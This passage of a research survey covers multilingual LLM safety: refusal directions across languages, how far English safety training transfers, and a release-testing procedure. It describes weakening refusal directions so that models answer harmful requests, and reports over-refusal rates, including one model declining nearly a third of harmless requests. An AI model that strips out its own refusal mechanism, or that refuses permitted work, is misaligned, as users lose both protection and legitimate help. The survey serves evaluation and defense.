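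Long conversations are another weak spot. On single requests about suicide and self-harm, pooled over languages, 99.3 percent of Fable 5.1's replies were harmless without a system prompt. In longer conversations about these topics, Anthropic judged its conduct appropriate throughout in only 60 percent of cases, with a margin of error of 14 points. On claude.ai, the figure was 94 percent. The single-request and long-conversation measures are not directly comparable, but errors are common enough in long conversations that their rate could differ considerably between languages. Anthropic does not name the languages of these conversations.

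Extending such tests to more languages would be complicated because another model plays the user. If that model writes clumsy Telugu, it may put less pressure on the model under test, which would then look safer in Telugu than it is. Native speakers would have to either check both sides of the conversation or write the user's messages in advance, though a fixed script cannot respond to what the model says.

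## Whether refusal has one internal representation or several

Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers far more often in Swahili than in English. It may represent refusal separately in each language and have learned it poorly in Swahili, or it may have a single representation that Swahili requests often fail to activate. Researchers cannot tell which is true from harmful-answer rates, so they compare the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

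### What a refusal direction is

A refusal direction is a direction in activation space associated with whether the model declines a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced the idea using English prompts. Researchers record activations for many harmful and many harmless requests, at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

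r = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests).

Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one request, but it keeps any consistent difference between the two sets, which could include length or tone. Researchers therefore also check that the direction affects behavior. Strengthening it should make the model refuse even harmless requests, as it did in the 2024 experiments.

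The name is slightly misleading because this subtraction may capture the model's recognition of harm rather than its decision to refuse. Some researchers call the result a harmfulness direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) measured recognition and refusal separately in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.16.

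Researchers can compare the refusal directions for two languages by angle, using cosine similarity, or by effect. To compare effects, they strengthen or weaken the English direction while the model reads Thai and measure how much its refusals change. Only a change in refusals shows that the model uses the English direction when it reads Thai.

### Nearly parallel directions in fourteen languages

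Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English requests into 13 other languages and tested open models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. When they weakened the refusal direction from English, the models answered many more harmful requests in every language. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had a similar effect. This result favors a neutral shared representation, because the English direction should have worked best if refusal were centered on English.

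Strengthening a refusal direction also worked across languages. Strengthening the English direction made Gemma 2 9B stop answering almost all harmful requests in most languages. In Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set, the share it answered fell from 58 to 28 percent. The refusal directions from different languages were close to parallel, and in Llama 3.1 8B their similarity peaked at around layer 12.

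Before averaging to compute the directions, Wang and colleagues dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. Their result therefore shows that refused requests look alike inside the model across languages, but many other harmful requests may never produce that internal state.

They attribute the remaining failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English. They measure this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. In Llama, English scored 0.50, Yoruba 0.32 and German 0.22. Poor separation by this measure can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered 83 percent of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5 percent in German, even though Yoruba had the higher score.

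### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment in three more languages with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik.

With rates this high, there is little room for a further increase. Ivanova therefore calculates what share of the remaining refusals disappears when she weakens a direction:

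Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before),

where c is the share of harmful requests answered. Weakening the English direction raised the Tajik rate from 92.0 to 99.1 percent, which is 7.1 of a possible 8 points, or 89 percent. The table gives Δ for every pair, based on the published rates.

| Source of the direction | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
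| English | 100% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 94% | 13% | 56% |
| Bashkir | 1% | 25% | −130% | −91% |
| Tajik | 30% | 63% | 6% | 0% |

Transfer is clearly asymmetric. The English direction works in all four languages, while the Bashkir direction has almost no effect in English and makes the model refuse more often in Bashkir itself. Ivanova concludes that neither the Bashkir nor the Tajik direction reliably changes refusal in any language. That conclusion is a little too strong for Tajik, whose direction accounts for 63 percent of the refusals in Belarusian. The results in the last two columns are also uncertain, because the model refused few requests in Bashkir and Tajik to begin with.

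The Bashkir direction probably failed because the model refuses so rarely in Bashkir that the average used to compute the direction is unreliable. The failure does not show that Bashkir has a separate refusal mechanism, since in that case the direction should at least have worked in Bashkir. Strengthening the English direction cut the share of harmful requests the model answered from 88 to 41 percent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 percent in Tajik. The model can therefore use the English direction in both languages, even though requests in those languages seldom activate it. These results come from one model, and Ivanova relied on her knowledge of related languages to check the machine translations.

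### Why similar angles need not mean similar effects

At layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the directions, the Bashkir direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the English one (cosine about −0.01), but the English direction still had a large effect on responses to Bashkir requests. The Tajik direction was also nearly perpendicular to the English one, but it worked fairly well in Belarusian.

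Part of the mismatch may arise because the directions most resemble the English one at different layers. The Bashkir direction was most similar to it at layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25, so a comparison at a single layer can miss the similarity.

Noise is another possible cause. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random error is almost perpendicular to any given direction. If the error in an estimate is n times as long as the true direction, the cosine between the estimate and the truth is about

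1 / √(1 + n²),

which is 0.71 for n = 1 and 0.32 for n = 3. Two languages could therefore share a direction exactly and still appear to have different ones. To check for this, researchers can estimate the direction twice in the same language from separate requests.

Directions that are very similar across languages do not always have a large effect when moved from one language to another. *PRISM* (2026) moved directions between five languages in three models that call software tools. The directions were most alike in Ministral, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, but moving them had the smallest effects there, partly because that model tolerated only weak interventions.

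These problems matter for the most pessimistic result. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, wrote harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting the translations. They measured how much of the English direction each language's own direction contains:

retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English).

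It was below 10 percent for every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27 percent. But the main comparison used layer 16 throughout, and the tokenizers split Amharic into many small pieces, which may have distorted its activations. The evidence is also correlational, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge, so the English direction could still affect refusal in these languages, as it did in Bashkir.

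### Three points at which refusal can fail

A shared direction can coexist with uneven refusal because a request has to activate it strongly enough. Let v be the harm direction, scaled to length 1, and give each request the score

s = h · v.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses when s exceeds 6. In English, harmful requests score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. In Hausa, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 1. The direction separates harmful from harmless requests in both languages, but the model refuses the harmful ones only in English.

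This is a case of weak recognition. A model might instead fail to recognize the harm at all, or recognize it clearly and answer anyway. Measuring the scores and then strengthening the harm signal can show which of the three is happening.

| Where refusal fails | Scores of harmful and harmless requests | Effect of strengthening the signal |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not recognize the harm | They overlap | It refuses harmful and harmless requests about equally |
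| It recognizes the harm weakly | They separate, but harmful requests score lower than in English | It refuses more, mostly when the request is harmful |
| It recognizes the harm but does not act on it | They separate, and harmful requests score as high as in English | Little change |

Experiments must also control for comprehension, because a model cannot recognize harm in a request it doesn't understand. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could state the goal of 99.2 percent of English requests, but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent of requests in four lower-resource languages.

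### Which failure the measurements find

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate these failures in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They computed one harm direction from ten high-resource languages and applied it to 13 others. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. Harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, as would be expected if the model recognized harm less well in those languages.

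Aziz and colleagues then trained a classifier on the activations, calibrated it with 64 examples per language, and strengthened the harm signal whenever the classifier flagged a request. Their published rates are enough to divide up the harmful requests in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Refused without help | Refused only with a stronger signal | Missed by the classifier and answered | Answered despite a stronger signal |
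|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 21% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 34% | 12% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 15% | 26% | 26% |

The third column is consistent with weak recognition of harm, but it is a net figure because the method also weakened the signal in requests that the classifier passed as harmless. The last column is consistent with a failure to act on recognized harm, although a stronger push might have worked for some of those requests. The fourth column comes closest to showing a failure to recognize harm, but the classifier may have missed information that the model had. The proportions vary so much between models that the paper's title is too general, especially for Llama.

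A more serious objection is that Aziz and colleagues' harmless requests were ordinary instructions that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a high AUC might reflect alarming words or a certain tone. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the test with XSTest, a set of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. They fitted probes on English activations only. The table gives the AUC in Qwen2.5-7B for some of the languages.

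| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With look-alikes, the English probe is barely better than guessing in Amharic, and Aya-Expanse-8B shows almost the same pattern. Translation could be part of the reason, because many of the look-alikes depend on English double meanings and a small translation model produced the other versions. To check, Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese came through about equally well, although the AUC fell far more in Telugu than in the other two. This is some evidence that poor translation doesn't explain the difference, but a back-translation can restore an English pun that made no sense in Telugu. Look-alikes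 written by native speakers would be a better test.

A probe fitted on English can also miss information that a model stores differently in another language. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) fitted a separate probe for each of 18 languages, using pairs of requests that differed only in the harmful phrase. In three small models, the AUC was at least 0.85 for Swahili and all the other languages except the lowest-resource ones. It approached chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. The replacement phrases were openly benign ("encouraging peace" for "inciting violence"), which made the task easier than XSTest. Still, the two results together suggest that these models hold some information about harm in Swahili that an English probe doesn't find.

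Ifebi and colleagues classify most failures as mixed, meaning that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were too weak. In a few cases in the lowest-resource languages, only harm recognition failed. They found no cases in which the model recognized harm at full strength but did not refuse.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, locate the problem later in the network. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of 19, the harm directions were nearly the same in all six languages, with cosines of about 0.90 between English and the others. The change in activations that accompanied refusal came later and was almost perpendicular to the harm direction.

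Sarvam sends each token through a few of its 128 "experts", small networks within a layer. The experts most associated with harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages at layer 11 (0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1) but hardly at all in the last layer (0.03). This seems to fit the hypothesis that languages share the middle layers but behavior is language-specific.

Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the gap between languages is not a failure to detect harm. But their figures also point to weak recognition, since the averages for harmful and harmless requests differed by 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the other languages. When they strengthened the harm signal for every generated token, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4 percent of the harmless ones. Strengthening the signal should not have worked if the later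 layers were ignoring it.

For languages with a reasonable amount of training text, the evidence favors a shared harm signal that is often too weak to trigger refusal outside English, followed by steps that differ between languages. For Amharic, Yoruba and other languages with little training text, small models may not recognize the harm reliably. Whether this holds for the largest commercial models is unknown, because these studies needed access to the weights.

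### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Refusal is easy to study because the outcome is nearly binary and thousands of test requests exist, but it is a poor proxy for safety as a whole. A model can refuse every harmful request and still flatter or deceive its users. A refusal direction shared across languages would not show that the representations behind flattery and deception are also shared.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of another trait. It computes an "assistant axis" for Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages by taking the model's average activations in its default state and subtracting its average activations while it plays 30 roles, such as a soldier or a shaman.

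The cosine between a language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise explains little of this range. Two separate English estimates had a cosine of 0.969 with each other, and two Swahili estimates had a cosine of 0.886, so if the two languages shared one axis, their estimates should have had a cosine of about √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.93. Some of the difference may instead reflect how well the model plays a role in each language, since it fully played its role in 82 percent of replies in high-resource languages but only 38 percent in low-resource ones.

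The choice of axis affected behavior much less than one would expect from the angles between the axes. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from its assistant state, using a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful answers only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis. A safeguard calibrated in English could still misfire, because the model's ordinary state in all 30 other languages fell below the threshold set for English.

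Evidence on character traits is more limited. Yoo and colleagues cite work by Kim and Kang (2026) in which directions for an "evil" persona transferred better from high-resource to low-resource languages than the reverse. *Personality Vector* (2025) reports that weight changes learned from English dialogue also shifted the personality of Korean and Chinese models in the intended direction. Both results suggest that languages partly share representations of traits, but neither shows that a trait has the same strength or limits in every language.

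Studies of honesty have seldom examined both internal representations and differences between languages. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that some directions for truth work across many subjects while others work in only one, but it does not compare languages. *Truth Knows No Language* (Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' truthfulness in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. Models did best in English and worst in Basque, with smaller gaps than expected, but the study measured their answers and not their activations.

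Little or no published work seems to examine whether models represent flattery the same way across languages. A first test could use questions that a model answers correctly in both English and Korean. Researchers would compare the model's activations in English when it agrees with a user's wrong opinion and when it disagrees, compute the direction that separates the two, and check whether that direction also predicts and changes the model's behavior in Korean.

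## How far safety training in English carries over to other languages

If languages share a refusal direction, training that strengthens refusal in English should also strengthen it in Korean or Swahili. Experiments since 2024 have measured how much of the benefit carries over. The results range from nearly full transfer to a model that became less safe.

### The transfer ratio

Let b be the harmful-answer rate before training and a the rate afterwards. For English-only training, the transfer ratio to language L is

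T = (b_L − a_L) / (b_E − a_E),

where E stands for English. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts the rate from 40 to 4 percent in English and from 45 to 27 percent in another language. Then T = 18 / 36 = 0.5, so half the benefit carries over. A ratio of zero means that the training did nothing in the other language, and a negative one means that it did harm there.

The ratio T depends on each language's starting rate of harmful answers. If the second language had started at 20 percent and dropped to zero, T would be only 0.56, even though no harmful answers remained. Researchers should therefore also report the remaining rate and the share of harmful answers removed, which in the first example is 90 percent in English and 40 percent in the other language. They should report over-refusal as well.

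A low ratio may mean that the model is bad at the second language, rather than that English data is the problem. If the same number of examples written in that language would have cut its rate only from 45 to 24 percent, the English examples produced 18 of a possible 21 points of reduction.

### Toxicity training in 2024

Early studies of refusal found that English training carried over poorly, even to Chinese. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found that it carried over much better on a different task, continuing a text without toxic language. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's weights to favor the better reply in each pair it is shown. All 24,576 pairs were in English. They then tested each model in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per prompt and counting the prompts that produced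 at least one toxic continuation.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 46.8% | 3.9% |
| BLOOM, 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% |
| Aya 23, 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% |

The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in them. Aya's balanced training mix gave it no visible advantage over Llama.

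In mGPT, the researchers found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that promoted toxic words in several languages at once. Turning these neurons down directly cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and the English training also made them less active. These shared neurons explain the transfer well, but toxicity may be an easy case, because a model can avoid slurs by suppressing a few groups of words, whereas to refuse a request it has to recognize what the user wants. The English training also made the text somewhat less fluent and, in the larger models, less varied.

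### Changing the languages in the safety data

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) tested refusal directly in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They started with two Llama 3.1 models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction, so both answered most harmful requests. They retrained the models with DPO on harmful requests in up to 12 European languages, with each request paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The table gives harmful-answer rates on 1,400 new requests per language. The lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

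| Training data | Examples | 8B: English | 8B: lower-resource | 70B: English | 70B: lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.7% | 59.0% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.5% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

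The transfer ratio for English-only training is similar in the smaller model (0.76) and the larger one (0.74), but after training the larger model gave nearly three times as many harmful answers in the lower-resource languages. The ratio therefore doesn't show how many harmful answers remain, and this is even clearer in individual languages. In the larger model, the rate of harmful answers fell from 49.8 to 1.4 percent in German and from 73.3 to 19.8 percent in Slovenian. Slovenian has the higher ratio (0.66 against 0.60) only because its rate started higher.

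Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient. Results from the larger model support this, since training on all 12 languages lowered the Slovenian rate to 1.5 percent. But the 12-language set was also 12 times as large, so the gain could come from the amount of data. Training on the same number of English examples, 34,668, would separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. In the smaller model, the lower-resource languages did better after training on English alone than after training on all 12 languages. The researchers also trained that model on single languages, and English gave the lowest rates overall, while Latvian and Lithuanian gave the highest. A developer who can afford safety data in only one language therefore has good reason to choose English.

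The models may have relearned refusal easily because they had been trained to refuse before, but that can't fully explain the result. The ordinary 8B model, with its refusal direction intact, answered 33.7 percent of the Slovenian requests, while the model retrained in English answered 2.1 percent. A more serious limitation is that every preferred reply was a refusal, so a low rate of harmful answers could partly reflect a tendency to refuse all requests, harmful or not.

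### Training only the parts that languages share

Two studies with almost the same design disagree about the effect of training on English-only data. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for neurons that matter for refusing harmful requests in English and retrained only those. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao and colleagues retrained connected chains of such neurons, which they call safety pathways. Both groups compared training Gemma-2-9B on English requests alone with training it on English requests and their translations. The rates are averages over slightly different sets of languages.

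| Part retrained | Test set | Before | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in attention steps | AdvBench-x | 7.8% | 42.9% | 0.3% |
| Neurons in attention steps | MultiJail | 10.9% | 23.5% | 1.6% |
| Pathways between layers | AdvBench-x | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Pathways between layers | MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |

If the English training had not transferred at all, the first row would have stayed at about 8 percent. It rose to 43 percent, so the training did damage. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety learned from English data does not carry over to other languages. A failed training run seems at least as likely an explanation, especially since English-only data cut the AdvBench-x rate in their Llama model from 30.2 to 7.2 percent. Their tables also warrant some caution, because one lists identical results for two different models.

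To identify the pathways, Miao and colleagues first found the neurons in each language that contributed to refusing 802 harmful requests but not to answering 1,000 ordinary ones. They then linked neurons in neighboring layers if they tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if resetting one to its usual value on harmless requests changed the other. Finally, they compared each language's links with those in English. Resetting the shared links in Llama-3.1-8B raised the AdvBench-x rate from 31.4 to 52.7 percent, while resetting the same number of random links had no real effect.

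They then trained only the weights on the English pathways, which make up 0.46 percent of Gemma's weights. Training on English data alone lowered the MultiJail rate from 12.32 to 3.87, while training on English and translated data together lowered it to 2.29. English data alone therefore achieved 84 percent of the combined improvement. The choice of pathways mattered less in Gemma than the paper's emphasis suggests, because a standard method that trains a small set of added weights reached the same MultiJail rate. The choice mattered much more in Qwen3-8B.

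A short calculation in the paper shows why English-only training can go either way. Let g_E be the gradient of the training error in English, and g_L the gradient in another language, both restricted to the shared weights. One small training step of size η on both languages changes the error in the other language by about

−η (g_E · g_L + α ‖g_L‖²),

where α is the weight on that language's own data. With English data alone, α is zero and everything depends on the first term. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the error falls in both languages. If they point in opposing directions, English training makes the other language worse. The second term always lowers the error, so even a little translated data is some insurance.

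Safety training also helped in languages left out of the training data. When Miao and colleagues left out one of five languages at a time, Gemma's average MultiJail rate in the missing language fell from 10.1 to 3.9 percent. Afrikaans improved least in relative terms, from 4.4 to 2.9 percent, while Bengali ended with the highest rate, 7.3 percent, down from 13.0. Because these models trained on several languages besides English, the result shows that multilingual safety data helps in additional languages, but not that English data alone would.

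The effect on over-refusal varied by model. On the XSTest prompts that look harmful but are harmless, refusals fell from 0.8 to 0.4 percent in Gemma and from 6.4 to 4.0 percent in Llama, but rose from 1.6 to 5.6 percent in Qwen. Miao and colleagues describe refusals as low and comparable to those of the original models, which understates the increase in Qwen.

### Using the model's own English safeguards

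A developer may not need written refusals in every language. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two copies of one model as teacher and student. The student receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher receives the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before replying in Bengali. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

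Qin and colleagues trained models on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested them in ten languages. Their method reduced Llama-3-8B's MultiJail failure rate in Swahili, which was not in the training data, from 69.5 to 4.1 percent, while ordinary DPO left it at 53.3 percent. Their method hardly changed the model's score on a multilingual knowledge test, whereas fine-tuning on example replies reduced it from 48.2 to 17.7 percent.

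Qwen-3-8B improved much less in Swahili, where its failure rate fell from 94.9 to 63.8 percent in the better of two versions. But Qin and colleagues counted invalid replies as failures, and these made up 57.1 of the 63.8 percentage points, while unsafe replies made up only 6.7. More safety data would do little for this model in Swahili until it can write the language. The method also requires a model that already behaves safely in English, and someone still has to translate the requests.

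### Whether faults spread too

Shared representations could also spread unwanted traits between languages. In emergent misalignment, training on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that this misalignment often spread from one subject to others, and that corrective training carried over to tasks it did not cover. These experiments varied the subject and the task, but there seems to be no direct test across languages.

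Evidence on whether harmless traits carry over to other languages is mixed. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) describes a model trained to be brief and to respond with Socratic questions, then tested in seven European languages. The brevity carried over, but the questioning failed in some languages under hostile prompts.

The closest evidence on unwanted traits comes from Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues' *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 harmless examples, either in English or translated into one of eight other languages, and then sent them 440 harmful requests in English and in the training language. The table gives the share of requests that the models answered.

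| Model | Training language | English requests: before → after | Requests in the training language: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | English | 30.2% → 65.5% | Same |
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 30.2% → 72.0% | 17.7% → 60.3% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 30.2% → 76.8% | 16.6% → 42.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 34.5% → 49.5% | 13.2% → 25.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 34.5% → 50.5% | 23.0% → 13.7% |

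Training in Portuguese raised the rate at which Gemma answered harmful requests by 42.6 points in Portuguese and 41.8 in English, so nearly all of the increase carried over to English. Training in Hindi made Llama less safe in English but apparently safer in Hindi. In the larger Gemma-3-4B, training in other languages generally lowered the rate in English, yet training in Portuguese made the model answer four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. A developer who tested only in English would have mistaken this for an improvement. The models had at most 4 billion parameters and the main training settings were aggressive, so larger models may change less.

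Researchers could test misalignment in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on bad English advice raises the rate of bad advice from 1 to 31 percent in English and from 1 to 25 percent in Korean. Corrective training in English then lowers the rate to 1 percent in English but only to 13 percent in Korean. The harmful training would have a transfer ratio of 0.8, and the correction a ratio of 0.4. Tests run only in English would miss the bad advice that Korean users still get.

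### System prompts and outside filters

Developers can also change a model's behavior through its system prompt, without retraining. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* tested 1,000 system prompts, built by randomly combining ten kinds of instruction. Asking for step-by-step reasoning was associated with higher accuracy and smaller differences between languages, while assigning a role or a style was associated with lower accuracy. Safety wording had no significant effect. An automatic search for better prompts improved the study's measures by 5 to 10 percent.

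The study suggests that safety wording lowers accuracy only slightly. Because these were not safety tests, they don't show whether the wording prevents harmful answers in Hindi. The claude.ai system prompt reduced harmful answers from Anthropic's models, at least on average across seven languages.

A filter outside the model can block harmful requests or replies, and developers can update it quickly. These filters commonly translate the text into English before checking it. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) warns that translation can change or lose the harmful intent. A filter that works in the original language avoids this problem, but it makes the same kinds of error as an AI grader, often in the languages where the model is also weakest.

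### What each hypothesis implies for training

The four hypotheses about world models lead to different policies.

| Hypothesis | What English-only training should achieve | What would still fail | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | Similar reductions in every language the model understands | Languages it understands poorly; local harms that no English example covers | Better general ability in weak languages; natively written examples of local harms |
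| One shared but English-centered model | Large reductions, but smaller ones in languages further from English | Harmful requests that the model recognizes only weakly; conduct that follows English norms | Translated data for the weaker languages; natively written data on local norms |
| Shared middle layers with language-specific stores of facts and habits | Better recognition of harm everywhere, with uneven refusals | Refusal habits, and facts such as local law | Translated requests with natively written replies; local facts |
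| Largely separate models | Little change outside English | Almost everything | Natively written data in each language; better general ability; filters until both are in place |

The Slovenian results are hard to reconcile with largely separate models, because English data alone removed most harmful answers. It is harder to tell the two middle rows apart from training results, since both predict partial transfer. A developer can still use the distinction by checking which training data helps. If translated requests are enough, the main problem was probably recognizing harmful requests in that language. If refusals improve only after training on replies in the language, the model's habits in that language probably matter more.

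The best policy may differ between languages within one model. Translated examples might be enough for Slovak, while Qwen-3-8B needs better general ability in Swahili first. Filters are worth having under every hypothesis, but they are the main defense only where the model cannot yet behave reliably.

### Translated data and over-refusal

Safety data translated from English may still reflect an English-speaking context, for example by referring to American laws, slurs and extremist groups. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tried to correct this with templates. They replaced the harmful phrases in an English request with labeled gaps, translated the rest, and filled the gaps in the target language with general terms, local references or harmless alternatives. The table shows some of their results for 200 original requests, expanded into as many as 60 languages.

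| Model | Harmful answers: original English | Harmful answers: translated | Harmful answers: localized | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |

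Olmo passed every English request but failed about one in seven translated ones, while Llama did worst in English, so a model's English results do not predict whether it will be more or less safe in other languages. Only the first Apertus model was less safe on average when requests included local references. This is mild evidence that translated data misses less than its critics fear, but the localized set was smaller and included only requests in which a local reference fitted. Oppong and colleagues likewise found that literal and localized requests in the same language produced very similar activations, although both were far from English. Translated examples may therefore also help models handle local wording.

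The second Apertus model gave far fewer harmful answers than the first but declined 25.1 percent of harmless requests, up from 10.2 percent. These rates probably overstate how often the models refuse harmless requests, because native or fluent speakers who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65 percent of the "harmless" labels. Disputed requests could in principle account for every refusal by GPT-OSS. But Qwen3.5 declined just 3.5 percent of the same set and gave almost no harmful answers, so a model can do well on both measures. Requests that share a template but differ in whether they are harmful are useful training data for this.

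### Rules that should hold everywhere and conduct that should adapt

*MPO* (2025) proposes another way to transfer safety from a model's dominant language. It argues that safety rules are universal and so can come from that language. This is reasonable for requests for help with bombs or fraud, but less so for insults, politics or family life. The paper leaves cultural values to later work. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) instead separates global harms from local ones. Zhang and colleagues, who anchored their safety training in English neurons, acknowledge that this could impose English-speaking norms on other cultures.

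Making a model treat languages more alike can also erase differences that users want. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) compared methods for aligning a model's languages and found that they improved general knowledge but worsened answers to culturally specific questions. These answers worsened most under the methods that transferred the most knowledge.

Many desirable differences between a model's answers in different languages depend on where the user is, and the input language is only a clue to that. The legal age for buying alcohol is 21 in the United States and 18 in France, so a French speaker in Chicago needs the American answer, in French. Manners depend more on the language itself, since a refusal that sounds plain in English may sound rude in Japanese.

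| Conduct | If only the language changes | If only the user's country changes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with serious harm | Same decision | Same decision |
| Stating the law | Same answer | The answer follows local law |
| Wording a refusal | Local manners, same decision | Usually little change |

A high transfer ratio can be a fault when behavior should differ between languages, as when training a model to be blunt in English makes its Japanese replies equally blunt. Developers should therefore decide which rules apply in every language before they measure transfer, and have native speakers write the training data for the other rules.

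### A release procedure

A developer who cannot test every language thoroughly should start with English, the languages most users write in, and the languages in the latest training data, followed by the languages most likely to be weak. Li and colleagues offer a quick way to find these weak languages. They gave mGPT 200 sentences in each language and checked whether the activations for each sentence were closest to those for its English translation. Languages with higher matching accuracy benefited more from the English toxicity training (r = 0.73). That correlation accounts for only about half of the variation, so developers can use the check to decide which languages to test first, but not to skip testing a language. They should also leave at least one language out of all safety training to test whether the training transfers to it.

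In each language, the developer measures the rates of harmful answers, over-refusal and incoherent replies, using the product's own system prompt and correcting for grader error. The developer has to set limits on the gap from English in advance. Reasonable starting values might be 3 percentage points for harmful answers and 5 for over-refusal, with an absolute limit on harmful answers because the English rate may also be too high. These values are a matter of judgment and should be stricter for more serious harms.

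Suppose the model answers 2 percent of 1,000 harmful requests in English and 5 percent of 1,000 in Telugu. The gap is 3 points, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.4 to 4.6. If the largest gap the developer will accept falls inside that interval, the developer should test more requests before releasing the model in Telugu. The model passes if the whole interval is below that limit and needs work if the whole interval is above it. For the most serious requests, one confirmed harmful answer should prompt action. Even if the model gives no harmful answers to 300 independent requests, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

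The pattern of failures suggests what to do next:

| Finding | First step |
|---|---|
| Many incoherent replies, or failed comprehension controls | Improve general ability in the language |
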